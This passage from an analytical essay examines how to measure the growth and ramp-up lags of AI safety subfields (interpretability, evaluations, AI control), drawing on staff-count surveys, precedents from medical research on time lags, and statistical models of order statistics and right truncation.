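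A commenter who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI, and asked whom the author was counting. The author agreed that the chart's figure of about 50 was too high and attributed the error to the constant model. DeepMind alone seems to account for the disagreement, since the rows for organisations that existed in 2015 add up to 56 with DeepMind's 30 people and 26 without them.

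Another commenter noticed that the author's estimates of past staff kept rising. In 2022 the author estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 the estimate for 2016 was over 100. The commenter suggested that the author might have kept discovering people who had already been in the field for years. If so, the present count was probably missing people too, and the true number might be 50 to 100% higher.

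In a reply, the author attributed the revision to the inclusion of more organisations and the switch from the linear model to the constant one, but did not say how much each contributed. The published list is detailed enough to estimate this. For 2016, the constant model gives 108 people, while the linear model applied to the same organisations gives roughly 33, which is below even the old ceiling of 50. The change of model is therefore enough to explain the whole jump. The 2025 total may still be too low, but this revision is poor evidence of that.

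*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* also collected other people's earlier estimates. The table compares these estimates, and the author's own total for 2022, with the constant model's sums for the 2025 list.

| Year | Earlier estimate of technical researchers | Constant model, from the 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 30 | 110 |
| 2020 | About 50 | 154 |
| 2021 | Fewer than 100 | 264 |
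| 2022 | About 300 | 386 |

The definitions surely differ from row to row, and the jump from under 100 to 300 in a year is a reason to be cautious about the middle column. Still, if the earlier estimates are right, the constant model is nearly four times too high for 2017 and less than a third too high for 2022. The error grows further back in time, as one would expect if the model gives young organisations the head counts they reached later.

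It also makes growth look slower than it was. Growth from about 300 people in 2022 to 604 in 2025 is about 26% a year, but the fitted curve gives 21%. One commenter compared the 21% with a guess of 30 to 40% for research on AI capabilities and concluded that safety was growing more slowly. That may be true, but part of the gap comes from the fitted curve.

### One category for each organisation

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives each organisation one category for its whole existence. This limits its series by category, which should otherwise be its most useful part for dating a subfield.

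Redwood Research is the clearest case. It is listed under "AI control" with a founding year of 2021 and 10 FTEs, so the series shows ten people working on control in 2021. Redwood probably turned to control only in mid-2023, so the series is about two years early. The series then adds one person in 2024, when a small organisation called Luthien enters the list. It omits the UK AI Security Institute's control team because all 50 of the institute's researchers are listed under "Evals".

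The interpretability count has the opposite error. It is zero until 2021, when Anthropic enters with 40 people, all of them counted as interpretability researchers. It leaves out OpenAI's Clarity team of 2019, because OpenAI is classed under "LLM safety", and Google DeepMind's interpretability team, because Google DeepMind is classed under miscellaneous research. By 2024 the category has 122 people, 57 of them at six organisations founded that year, the largest being the startup Goodfire.

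The series also starts evaluations too late. It lists nobody before 2023 and then 100 people at once, at METR, Apollo and the UK institute. But METR's evaluators had worked inside the Alignment Research Center since 2022, which the list puts under theoretical research.

So the same method dates control too early and the other two subfields too late, and no single correction, such as shifting every series by a year or two, would fix both errors. On these charts, control and interpretability appear to have acquired staff in the same year, two years before evaluations. The team records in the earlier sections put interpretability first, evaluations second and control last.

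### A survey that comes out every year

The Shallow Review makes new staff estimates each year, which avoids having to reconstruct them later. It is a long annotated list of research agendas in technical AI safety, many with a rough number of full-time equivalents. Gavin and collaborators began the series in 2023 with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) followed, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the third edition.

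The reviewers chose the word "shallow" deliberately. They spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025, used only public information, and describe themselves as non-specialists in almost everything they cover. Their staff estimates are often wide ranges, and several from 2023 end in a question mark. These are also guesses, but the reviewers made each one in the year it describes.

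If the whole estimated range for an agenda is below a threshold in one edition and above it in the next, the agenda passed the threshold between the two editions. This dates the crossing to within about a year. If either range includes the threshold, the two editions cannot bracket the date. An agenda that was already above the threshold in 2023 has only a latest possible date.

Under this last rule, the reviews can only be used for thresholds larger than two people, because all the relevant entries were already well above two in the first edition.

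| Entry | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability, main entry | 80? | 100+ | No single entry; "reverse engineering" has 100–200 |
| Sparse autoencoders, or "sparse coding" | No separate figure | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Control | 10? | 9 | 5–50 |

### Interpretability in three editions

The count for mechanistic interpretability passed 100 people between the first two editions, but some of the twenty or more extra people may already have been listed under other headings, because the entry's scope changed. In 2023 it covered the complete reconstruction of a model's algorithms from the bottom up. The 2024 entry was a catch-all that the reviewers said overlapped heavily with its neighbours, and they noted that most such research no longer aimed at full reconstruction.

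Head counts for sparse autoencoders are easier to compare between years, since the 2024 and 2025 entries describe the method in almost the same words. The two entries' ranges meet at 50, so the agenda seems to have reached about 50 people between late 2024 and late 2025. Even that much growth is a little surprising, because Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved most of its effort away from the method. Other groups may have more than made up for it, or the reviewers may have found more of them, since the 2025 edition has about 800 links, up from 300 the year before. Arb Research gives both explanations for the longer list: "We looked harder and the field has grown."

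The 2025 edition also has no total for interpretability to compare with the 80 or the 100. It divides the subject into 14 entries with staff estimates, which add up to between 384 and 934 people. The upper figure is larger than the entire technical field on the growth analysis's list. The sum counts many researchers more than once because the reviewers let the same people appear under several agendas. For example, "Pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" have identical lists of names and the same estimate of 30 to 60. In 2023 the reviewers had tried to assign each piece of work to one cluster, though even then Gavin warned of "substantial overlap" between categories.

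### Control in three editions

In the 2023 and 2024 reviews, the heading "Control the thing" covered any attempt to influence a model's behaviour, including the ordinary training that companies give their chatbots, for which the reviewers estimated about a thousand people. AI control in the sense used here was one small entry under that heading. In 2025 the reviewers dropped the heading and split much of the list into "black-box" and "white-box" work, so a series of head counts based on the heading would reach about a thousand and then end.

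The small entry's 2023 estimate of ten is more than twice the four full-time staff that Redwood's leaders remember having when they wrote the first control paper. The researchers named in the entry were all from Redwood in both 2023 and 2024. The 2025 entry added the UK institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so its estimate of 5 to 50 covers more employers than the 2024 estimate of 9. The lower end of that range is hard to believe, because the UK institute alone was advertising a place in a control team of 11 in spring 2025.

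The reviews therefore can't establish both an earliest and a latest date for control reaching any given size between 10 and 50 people, the sizes at which one would most want to track a young subfield. Taken literally, the last two estimates are consistent with the number of people working on control nearly halving in a year or growing more than fivefold.

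## Time lags in medical research as a precedent

Medical researchers faced the same measurement problem when they asked how long research takes to reach patients. Many settled on 17 years without agreeing on what that number measured. Their later attempts to measure the lag better are a useful precedent for dating when an AI safety subfield gained dedicated teams.

### Three estimates of 17 years

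Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers that put a number on some part of the journey from research to patient care. Few of the numbers were comparable. Here are three of the lags they collected:

| Subject | Count starts | Count ends | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS trials | Researchers submit a paper | A journal publishes it | Median 0.8 |
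| Heart attack treatments | A journal publishes a clinical trial | Experts recommend the treatment | 6 to 13 |
| Drugs | Scientists do the research that makes the drug possible | The drug goes on sale | 11 to 67, mean 28 |

Even so, 17 years appeared in three estimates. Balas and Boren, in *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000), combined delays from separate studies to reach that figure. Grant, who co-wrote the review, had traced five advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of citations. Three took 17 years, one took 13 and another took 21. In a 2009 book, Wratschko gave a range of 10 to 17 years from a drug's discovery to its sale.

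The agreement may be a coincidence. Morris and colleagues also suggest that long lags are hard to measure because citation indexes, other records and people's memories don't go back far enough. That would cap the estimates and bring their averages closer together.

People kept citing the 17-year figure after it was criticised. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, looked at 135 recent articles that cite Balas and Boren and found that 77 repeat it. Even Wooding and Grant later co-wrote a paper, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (Hanney, Wooding and colleagues, 2020), that describes several studies as coalescing around 17 years, though it repeats the warning that the studies use different end points.

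### The trouble with adding averages

Balas and Boren took nine procedures, such as flu vaccination and mammography, and divided each one's current rate of use by the number of years since its landmark trial. Use grew by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year, so a typical procedure would reach a 50% rate of use in

50 / 3.2 ≈ 15.6 years

Other studies suggested that evidence takes at least 6.3 years to reach reviews, papers and textbooks. Subtracting this from 15.6 years left 9.3 years for evidence to move from the literature into practice. The rest of the 17 years presumably comes from delays before publication, such as the time between a journal accepting a paper and publishing it.

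Morris and colleagues object that one of the component studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and that using the whole range changes the total from 17 years to 17 to 23 years. They are right about the general point that when someone adds up averages, a poor estimate of one stage carries into the total, and later writers who quote the total can't see it.

But the correction also has a problem. Balas and Boren got the 9.3 years by subtraction, so a longer wait for the textbooks would shorten the final step and leave the total unchanged. If evidence took 13 years to reach the literature, under three of the 15.6 years would remain. Getting 23 requires lengthening one stage without shortening the next. This mistake is easy to make when stages come from different sources, and Morris and colleagues seem to have made it, though they warn about sums of this kind.

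The result also depends on whether one averages speeds of adoption or waiting times. Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks had reached a 20% rate of use about 18 years after their landmark trial, and at that pace they would take 45 years to reach 50%. Mammography needed less than 11 years. Balas and Boren averaged the speeds of nine procedures, which gives 15.6 years to reach 50%. Averaging the nine waiting times from the same data gives about 20 years, because a few very slow procedures count for more.

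*So what?*, a 2025 article on the impact of implementation research, cites a newer study of five cancer-control practices, which took an average of 15 years to get from publication to implementation. Balas and Boren's 17-year estimate includes time before publication, so their comparable figure is 15.6 years.

Suppose one study of AI safety subfields found an average of eight months from first paper to job advert, and another found an average of six months from job advert to dedicated team. Adding them to get 14 months would be safe only if both studies covered the same subfields and used the same advert for each. If the samples differed, the total might not match the actual lag in any subfield.

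### How an assumed lag changes a decision

Grant and Wooding had also helped estimate the return on British research into heart disease between 1975 and 2005. With an assumed lag of 17 years, the health benefits alone gave a return of 9% a year. Morris and colleagues report that a lag of 10 years raises this to 13%, and a lag of 25 years lowers it to 6%. A funder who could earn 8% elsewhere would therefore pay for the research if the lag were 17 years but not if it were 25.

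This holds only for a funder who counts nothing but health benefits. Wider benefits to the economy added 30 percentage points to the rate of return, enough to make the research look worthwhile at any of these lags. The original report's closing chapter, *Our contribution, our conclusions and main reservations, and a research agenda*, adds that changing the lag also changed which time periods the researchers could compare, so some of the difference between the rates may be an artefact. Still, the researchers could not calculate a rate of return without assuming a lag.

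### From nearly 200 markers to 11

Medical researchers usually divided the research process into phases separated by "gaps", but they disagreed about where the gaps were. In 2011 another group proposed the process marker model, which replaces gaps with dated events, such as the submission of a pilot proposal, the first study in humans, a patent application and approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. An analyst can measure the time between any two of these events without first deciding where research as a whole begins.

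Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, had to change the model when they tried to use it for case studies. Collecting all its dates would have taken far too much work. The model also seemed to assume one key study at each stage, which is reasonable for a drug but not for a talking therapy, where many groups may run overlapping trials for decades. Finally, it put everything on one line from research to health, which left little room for the work of passing a treatment from one group of people to another.

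They began with nearly 200 candidate markers from the model and other papers, cut these to about 130, and ended with 11. As far as possible, each marker should have an unambiguous date, be important for measuring or understanding the lag, and be available from generally accessible records.

Six of the 11 markers concern research: the start of a key study, the start of data collection, the main publication, patents, a key early review, and a systematic review of trials. The others are regulatory approval, first routine use, a national policy or guideline, a decision to pay for the treatment, and the point at which it becomes standard practice. This last marker hardly has a clear date, and Hanney and colleagues say only that it "will vary by intervention". They probably kept it because it matters most to patients.

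They then placed the markers on overlapping tracks, in four groups: discovery research, research in humans, public policy, and clinical practice. They measured the time spent on a track from its start to the start of activity on the next, even if work on the earlier track continued.

Research stages can overlap, as they did in screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms, which are swellings in the body's main artery that can burst. Researchers started a community study in 1984 and reported it in 1991, but a large randomised trial had already begun in 1989. Hanney and colleagues counted the community study as five years, from 1984 to 1989. Counting all seven years and then adding the length of the trial would have included 1989 to 1991 twice.

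### What happened in seven cases

The test covered two drugs, a screening programme, smoking reduction, two uses of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT, a talking therapy), and early intervention for schizophrenia. Each lag ran from when researchers had defined a clear intervention and selected it for testing to when a national roll-out began in the UK. Smoking reduction had several possible starting points, so one had to be chosen.

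The matrix of tracks was at least partly usable in all seven cases. The total time was 20 years for the antipsychotic olanzapine, 26 for aneurysm screening and 49 for CBT for depression. The matrix also showed how long individual stages took. For amlodipine, a drug for high blood pressure, the large late-stage trials started three years after the first trial in humans began, and the first review of the research came ten years after that.

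Fixing the type of end point did not always produce a single time lag. Britain banned tobacco advertising on television 26 years after smoking was first linked to ill health, and introduced a wider ban 54 years after that link. Both bans are implemented national policies, but choosing the later one more than doubles the lag.

The method worked best for the drugs, because patent offices and regulators had recorded dates. For olanzapine, the team found the date of the animal tests in a court case about a patent. CBT had no patents or licences, and the stages of drug testing didn't apply to it. In early intervention for schizophrenia, policymakers acted before anyone had published a review of the research, so two stages came in the reverse of the expected order. Some dates were estimates, and the cases generally stopped short of measuring improvements in health.

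Cutting the list to 11 also removed useful information. One important amlodipine trial stopped early, and the researchers then published quickly, but the short list didn't include the end of a trial, so the team had to go back to the longer list to see how quickly. The seven cases took so much work that a much larger set would need new funding, yet seven were too few for general conclusions. The team had also picked cases where it expected to make progress, so the method might do worse on others.

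Hanney and colleagues came to regret the word "lag" because it suggests that somebody was slow, when much of the time went into establishing that treatments were safe and worked. They recommend "time elapsed" for the total and "lag" only for undesirable delays. Ramp-up lags in AI safety are elapsed time in this sense, and a long lag may only mean that people took a while to find out whether an idea was worth a team.

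### What carries over to research teams

The easiest practice to borrow from medical research is a fixed end point. Reviewers of drug development found more agreement about where to stop measuring a time lag than about where to start, because most studies stopped when the drug was licensed. The equivalent for AI safety is to use one definition of a dedicated team for every subfield, even where a named team or a conference would be easier to date.

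Even for vaccines, it is hard to decide when the research began. Hanney and colleagues (2020) note that the time lag for a COVID-19 vaccine could be counted from 11 January 2020, when a Chinese team published the virus's genetic sequence. But Sarah Gilbert's group at Oxford had already been working on a vaccine against a related coronavirus, so its discovery research began well before that. AI control is similarly hard to date because Redwood's first paper followed an older literature on AI boxing.

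Separate tracks also suit a research subfield, where the natural ones are ideas, people, money and meetings. Of the five markers for AI safety, first papers belong under ideas, job adverts and named teams under people, funding calls under money, and workshops under meetings. In AI control, Redwood's researchers were working on the idea before they published it, so the people track starts before the first paper. The funding call and the first conference came in 2025. A single sequence from idea to money to team would put these events in the wrong order.

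Funding for AI control must also have begun before its first public marker, because somebody was paying Redwood's staff in 2023. Hanney and colleagues had a similar problem with NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines in England. NICE's 2002 recommendation of olanzapine looks late, but NICE had only recently begun to publish guidelines.

The three selection criteria are also useful in AI safety, but they conflict more there because the most important date, when the second person started, is the one least often recorded. CBT is a closer parallel to AI safety than amlodipine is, because it spread through many small studies and depended on training enough therapists.

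AI safety lacks the standard dates that medicine has for measuring lags. Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026), in *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?*, plan to measure the lag again for 159 articles on trials of anaemia drugs in people with kidney disease. They will count from when the results first became public, whether in a preprint, a trial register or a journal, to the first systematically derived recommendation that used them. Two people will check the starting dates independently.

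AI safety has no regulator that approves subfields and no register where employers must record new teams. The events in a subfield's development also have no required order, whereas a drug company normally has to finish its main trials before it can get a licence.

If a source gives only the year of an event, Alper and colleagues will assume it happened in June, which can put the date off by about half a year. That hardly matters for a lag of 17 years, but if an AI safety team formed within a year of the first paper, the same error could reverse the order of the two events.

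## How the choice of marker changes the lag

Mechanistic interpretability had a dedicated team at least four months before its first paper, but its first academic workshop under that name came more than four years after the paper. The evidence for both events is good, but using one rather than the other as the marker changes the ramp-up lag by at least 56 months.

### Lags from the first paper

Some of the dates are exact only to the month, so the table counts calendar months and ignores days:

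lag = 12 × (marker year − paper year) + (marker month − paper month)

The lag can be off by almost a month either way. A negative lag means the marker came before the paper. A lag marked ≤ is the longest possible, used where a marker has only a latest possible date, and a lag marked ≥ is the shortest possible. A blank means no date is available, though the event may still have happened.

| Subfield and first paper | Dedicated team | Job advert | Named team | Funding call | Workshop or conference |
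|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability: *Zoom In*, March 2020 | −26 to −4 | ≤ 40 | ≤ 38 | 19 | 52 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations: *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, May 2023 | −16 to −8 | −10 | −8 | 6 (partly on the subfield) or 20 to 22 (devoted to it) | ≤ −3 |
| AI control: Redwood's first control paper, December 2023 | −12 to 0 (probable) | ≤ 14 | ≤ 15 | 13 to 15 | 15 |
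| Interpretability in the NLP community: analyses published by 2016 | | | | | ≥ 13 |

The blanks in the last row are unsurprising because universities rarely announce a professor and two doctoral students as a team, though they presumably paid people to do that work.

The 19 months for interpretability run from March 2020, when Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In*, to Open Philanthropy's call of October 2021:

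12 × (2021 − 2020) + (10 − 3) = 19

The lag to the call is 19 months and 18 days. The call fits the subfield better than its general heading suggests, because Beckstead and Bergal, who wrote it, were particularly interested in scaling mechanistic interpretability to larger models. The lag from March 2020 to the ICML workshop of July 2024 is 12 × 4 + (7 − 3) = 52 months.

Open Philanthropy's control call was open by 10 March 2025. In it, Open Philanthropy mentioned its "recently launched" call on capability evaluations, which dates from January 2025 at the earliest. Unless somebody edited either page later, both calls came out between January and March 2025. The lag is then 13 to 15 months, or about 14, for control and 20 to 22 months for the call devoted to evaluations. Using the first ControlConf, in March 2025, as the marker for control gives a lag of 12 × 2 + (3 − 12) = 15 months.

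For the evaluations team, PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*, a repost of the group's own announcements, gives only a year: ARC hired Barnes and incubated the team in 2022. Counted from the paper of May 2023, that puts the lag between

12 × (−1) + (1 − 5) = −16 and 12 × (−1) + (12 − 5) = −5

ARC's September 2022 advert brings the later limit of the lag forward to −8 months. Using 4 December 2023, when METR announced its new name and independence, would instead give a lag of +7 months, and the same group of people would seem to have arrived after a paper that cites their work.

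### Which subfield was quickest?

The team column can't settle this because its three intervals overlap, and all three subfields could have had the same lag of minus ten months. The column does show that no subfield's first paper came out before its first dedicated team had formed, though for control this depends on counting Redwood as a dedicated team in 2023.

The advert and named-team columns don't give a ranking either, because the figures for interpretability and control are only upper limits and the true lags could be much shorter. The two columns also overlap. ARC's September advert gives the team name as well as the staff posts, and the job board's copy of the UK institute's advert already has the heading "Control Team".

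In the funding column, evaluations has either the shortest or the longest lag, depending on which funding call is used. Its lag is 6 months if measured to the agent-benchmark call of November 2023, which was only partly about dangerous capabilities, compared with 13 to 15 months for control and 19 for interpretability. If measured to the call devoted to evaluations, its lag is longer than both.

Other choices also change where evaluations rank. In November 2024 the AI Security Institute launched a bounty for new tests of dangerous capabilities. If a bounty counts as a funding call, the lag is 18 months, which puts evaluations second. Under the wider definition that includes alignment tests, the 2021 call qualifies and the lag is −19 months. The lag for this one cell varies by up to 41 months, depending on how much of a call has to be about the subfield.

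The workshop column gives the clearest order, with evaluations first, control second and interpretability far behind. But it compares different kinds of events: a one-day meeting, a conference run by its own hosts and a workshop at ICML.

Counting the invitation-only interpretability workshop at MIT in 2023 would cut interpretability's lag to between 34 and 45 months, but the subfield would still be last. Requiring evaluations to have an event with a public programme would change more. One candidate is the *Vienna Alignment Workshop* (2024), which included governance and evaluations as a theme and took place six days before the ICML workshop, in the same city. Using it would give evaluations a lag of 14 months, close to control's 15, but it is a poor substitute for an evaluations workshop because it covered alignment generally.

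Using BlackboxNLP as interpretability's first workshop would reverse the order of interpretability and control, putting interpretability well ahead, because BlackboxNLP took place 15 to 26 months before *Zoom In*. But this comparison is flawed because it matches one community's paper with another community's workshop.

### Changing the opening event

Choosing an earlier opening event for a subfield adds the same number of months to every lag in its row. This can change how the subfields rank against each other, but not the order of the markers within a subfield.

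If interpretability's count starts with BlackboxNLP in 2018, the lag to the funding call becomes 34 to 45 months and the lag to the ICML workshop 67 to 78. Interpretability then got its funding call at least a year slower than evaluations did, rather than slightly faster, as it did when counted from *Zoom In*. The team lag becomes −11 to 22 months, because OpenAI's Clarity team may have formed before or after BlackboxNLP.

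Measuring instead from Olah's own first work, also in 2018, gives the same funding and workshop lags but a more useful team lag. The second person can't have joined before Olah began, so that lag is between 0 and 22 months.

The obvious alternative marker for control is the older literature on containing or "boxing" an AI system. Interpretability took 52 months to get its first conference, and the first ControlConf took place in March 2025, 52 months after November 2020. The boxing literature began before November 2020, so by this marker control took longer than interpretability. Any starting date before June 2023 also makes control slower than interpretability to get a funding call.

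Interpretability also has older roots. Counted from the NLP papers of 2016, its lag to the ICML workshop is at least 91 months. Control's lag would exceed that minimum only if it were counted from a boxing paper published before August 2017. With starting points this early, the ranking depends mostly on how far back one searches.

A more consistent approach is to start each count from the first known work on the idea, or public statement of it, by the group that later built the subfield. For evaluations this is Barnes's advert of July 2022, which adds 10 months to every lag in the row. For interpretability it is Olah's keynote of 2019, which adds 3 to 14 months. For control it is Redwood's planning, probably from about June 2023, which adds 6 months. The workshop order stays the same, with lags of at most 7 months for evaluations, 21 for control and 55 to 66 for interpretability. The funding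 order also stays the same, but by smaller margins (16, 19 to 21 and 22 to 33 months) and only if the 2023 agent-benchmark call is counted.

The time between two markers doesn't depend on the opening event, though it does depend on which call or workshop is used. Interpretability's academic workshop came 33 months after its funding call, while control's first conference came at most two months after its call. Evaluations had a workshop at least nine months before the agent-benchmark call. Small dating errors matter more when the events are close together. *Announcing ControlConf 2026* misdates the first conference by one month, to February 2025, which could be enough to put it before the funding call.

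### Why the markers fall where they do

A paper comes out months after work on it begins, and the delay varies a good deal even within one organisation. The first control paper took about four months, but Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that Redwood's follow-up on AI agents took 16 or 17. If the first paper had also taken 16 months from August 2023, it would have come out in December 2024. Assuming the London conference had still gone ahead on the same date, the lag between them would have been 3 months instead of 15, even though work on control would have started no later.

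This also explains the negative team lags, because people in all three subfields were already working on the subject when the first paper came out.

Team announcements follow hiring, which is often slow. A note at the top of the July 2022 advert for contractors shows that Barnes was still looking for people on 9 September. One person who answered the advert did some paid work but stayed only briefly. A job advert in a new subfield can therefore appear months before there is a stable team to announce.

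**Funding calls** follow the funder's calendar, so each lag depends partly on how soon after a paper the next call came. Most of the calls used here came from Open Philanthropy, in October 2021, November 2023 and early 2025. If Redwood had published in September 2024, the lag to the 2025 call would have been 4 to 6 months, without the funder having acted any faster.

The choice of topics also depends on the funder's staff. Open Philanthropy wrote in the 2025 call that its list was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew, and that the call was partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding. A topic can therefore appear on the list because an evaluator knows it well, before many researchers have sought funding for it.

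Interpretability's funding lag is 19 months if counted to the 2021 call for proposals and 25 months if counted to the award of the grants. Applicants had until 10 January 2022, and Beckstead and Bergal expected to make final decisions by late March. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) gives April 2022 as the award date for $14,459,002, most of the eventual $15.7 million.

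**Workshops** at large conferences need enough people with something to present, and organisers have to fit the conference's yearly timetable. The timetable explains little of interpretability's 52-month lag. ICML (2024) lists 12 May as the opening date for submissions, 29 May as the deadline, 23 June for decisions and 27 July for the event, which is 11 weeks from opening to event. The proposal stage might extend this to half a year, if ICML's process resembles NeurIPS's. Missing a deadline could add several months, or a year for organisers who want a particular conference.

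Most of the delay must have come from the community, because interpretability had plenty of researchers before many of them saw an academic workshop as the place to meet. The workshop accepted 93 papers after a submission window of 17 days, so a lot of researchers had suitable work ready or nearly ready. Yet its organisers described the field as separate threads in industry and academia, with slightly different notation and terminology.

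ControlConf's hosts could simply book a venue and invite people. *London ControlConf 2025* lists 19 sessions, some on related subjects such as AI welfare and computer security. An event like this needs much less finished research. That probably explains more of the difference between 15 and 52 months than any difference in how quickly the two subfields grew.

### Matching the marker to the question

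Historians who want to know when people first worked on a subfield full time should use the dedicated team as the marker, even when its date interval is wide. They should measure the lag from the first work or the first statement of the idea, because the team may have written the first paper itself. This gives a lag of 0 to 22 months for interpretability. For evaluations, the lag is −6 to 2 months from Barnes's advert, so historians can't use the records to date the idea separately from the team. The same is true of control, because Redwood's staff worked out the idea themselves.

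The first paper is a good starting point for measuring how soon *another* employer formed a team. Anthropic's interpretability team formed 10 to 21 months after *Zoom In*, and the UK institute's control team formed 4 to 16 months after Redwood's paper. In evaluations, Apollo Research had probably started a team by the month the defining paper came out. Interpretability is a less clear case of an idea spreading, because Olah moved to Anthropic and brought the research with him.

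Job adverts are the right marker for someone who wants to know when outsiders could apply for work in a subfield. The first advert for any post counts, even if the post is on an existing team. The funding call matters more for a researcher who already has a university post. For anyone whose salary depends on a grant, the right marker is the award date, which came about six months after the call in the 2021 round.

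A named team helps show when an employer was willing to be publicly associated with a subfield, but it is a poor guide to when the employer began staffing that subfield.

Academic recognition requires a workshop that a conference's chairs have chosen from competing proposals. The 2024 ICML workshop meets that test, but neither ControlConf nor the February 2023 evaluations event clearly does. If no large conference has yet accepted a workshop on AI control, the comparable lag for control was at least 36 months as of December 2026.

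## What comparisons across subfields can and cannot show

AI control had its first conference 15 months after its first paper, while mechanistic interpretability took 52 months to get an academic workshop under its name. This difference doesn't establish that newer subfields have shorter lags, or that AI safety as a field now responds faster to new problems. The two events aren't alike. Even if they were, employers must have become quicker, not just more numerous, and the sample must include slow and failed subfields. Nothing else that affects hiring can have changed, and the difference must be too large to be due to luck.

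### More employers, shorter waits

Suppose an employer starts a team after an exponential wait, which means that the chance of starting one next month is the same however long the employer has already waited. If the average wait is m months, the probability that this employer still has no team after t months is e^(−t/m). For n employers acting independently, the probability that none of them has a team is

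(e^(−t/m))ⁿ = e^(−nt/m)

If n employers independently take exponentially distributed times to form a team, each with mean m, the wait for the first team is also exponential, with mean m/n. If each employer takes 60 months on average, the first team appears after an average of 60/5 = 12 months with five employers and 60/30 = 2 months with thirty. The average lag is 10 months shorter with thirty employers, even though each employer is just as slow.

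Once the first team exists, n − 1 employers remain. Exponential waits have no memory, so these employers are in the same position as at the start, and the gap before the second team averages m/(n − 1). Koski, in *Order Statistics for Independent Exponential Variables*, proves that each later gap follows the same pattern. Adding the gaps gives the expected time to the k-th team, a result that also appears in *Measuring Dependencies of Order Statistics* (2020):

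m × [1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)]

With m = 60, the expected times in months are:

| Team | 5 employers | 30 employers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 2 |
| Second | 27 | 4.1 |
| Third | 47 | 6.2 |
| Fifth | 137 | 10.7 |

The number of possible employers has grown. On the 2025 list of technical safety organisations behind the earlier head counts, 13 existed by the end of 2018 and 49 by the end of 2023. Many of the 49 are too small or too specialised to start a control team, but even employers that are unlikely to start one shorten the expected wait for the first team. When the average waits differ, the combined rate is the sum of the individual rates, each of which is one divided by the mean wait (Bibinger, 2013, *Notes on the sum and maximum of independent exponentially distributed random variables*). If 25 newcomers with an average wait of 600 months each join the original five,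 the combined rate is 5/60 + 25/600 = 1/8 a month, and the average wait for the first team falls from 12 months to 8.

The weakest assumption is that employers act independently. Employers in AI safety read the same papers, apply to the same funders and hire from the same small pool of people. Olah worked on interpretability at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, for example, so those two teams were hardly independent. If all employers are waiting for a single event, such as a funding call, thirty are no quicker than one, and the first team takes 60 months. If they instead act independently until one starts a team and then copy it, the first team still arrives after m/n months, but the later ones come sooner than the formula predicts. The later teams could also be delayed if the first employer has hired the few qualified people or the others decide that the problem is already being handled well.

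I think a lag that shrinks because there are more employers still counts as a faster response by the field as a whole. Anyone who worries that nobody will study a new danger cares when the first team starts, not who pays it. But the shorter lag doesn't show that any employer has become more alert. The two claims also lead to different predictions. If the lag shrank only because the number of employers grew, it will stop shrinking when that number stops growing.

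An analyst can test whether employers themselves became quicker to form teams by measuring the share that have a team after a fixed time. In the model, this share averages 1 − e^(−t/m) regardless of the number of employers, n. After 24 months, the average is 33% for both five and thirty employers.

### The slow cases are still waiting

Right truncation is the bias that arises when a sample includes only cases that have already reached the end point. Suppose every subfield's lag follows the same exponential distribution, with a mean of 24 months. If an analyst averages the lags of subfields that opened exactly 12 months ago and already have teams, the average will be too low because none of those lags can exceed 12 months.

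The size of the error follows from splitting the overall mean at 12 months, the method in the University of Oslo's *Extra exercise*, a statistics handout. Let M be the mean of the lags shorter than 12 months. A lag that has already lasted 12 months has another 24 to go on average, so the longer lags have a mean of 36. The probability of a longer lag is e^(−12/24) ≈ 0.607, which leaves 0.393 for the shorter ones:

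24 = 0.393 × M + 0.607 × 36

M = (24 − 0.607 × 36) / 0.393 ≈ 5.5 months

For subfields that opened 60 months ago, the same calculation gives an average lag of 18.6 months. The average would therefore appear to fall from 18.6 months to 5.5 between the two groups even if nothing had changed.

We can also infer very little about the true mean from the 5.5 months. If the true mean were 240 months, the few teams that formed within the first year would still have an average lag of just under 6 months, because their lags would be spread almost evenly over those 12 months.

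Including the subfields without teams corrects the error. Of every 100 subfields in the example, about 39 have a team after a year and 61 don't. Each of the 61 has contributed 12 months of waiting. For exponential lags, the estimated mean is the total waiting time divided by the number of teams:

(39 × 5.5 + 61 × 12) / 39 ≈ 24 months

The 61 lags are right-censored, meaning we know only that they exceed 12 months. Charniga and colleagues note that omitting right-censored cases has the same effect as right truncation. They recommend survival methods such as the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which does not assume that lags follow an exponential distribution. Each time a team forms, the analyst multiplies the estimated share of subfields without a team by the fraction of subfields still under observation that remain without one.

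In an invented example of five subfields, two gained teams after 4 and 10 months, and three still had none when last observed at 6, 18 and 30 months. The estimated share without a team is 4/5 after month 4. The subfield last observed at 6 months then drops out of the count. At month 10, one of the remaining three gains a team, so the share falls to 4/5 × 2/3 ≈ 53%. More than half of the subfields would therefore wait longer than 10 months, whereas the two completed lags average 7 months.

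Medical researchers have encountered this bias. *On a simple estimation of the proportional odds model under right truncation* explains that studies of AIDS from blood transfusions could include only patients who fell ill before the study ended, so short incubation periods were too common in the data. A similar problem affected early estimates for COVID-19. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* gives a mean incubation period of 3.49 days from 65 cases without a correction for truncation, and 4.69 days with one. A later set of 162 cases gave 4.84 days, close to the corrected figure. Charniga and colleagues note that the uncorrected estimate would have supported a 10-day quarantine and the corrected one 14 days.

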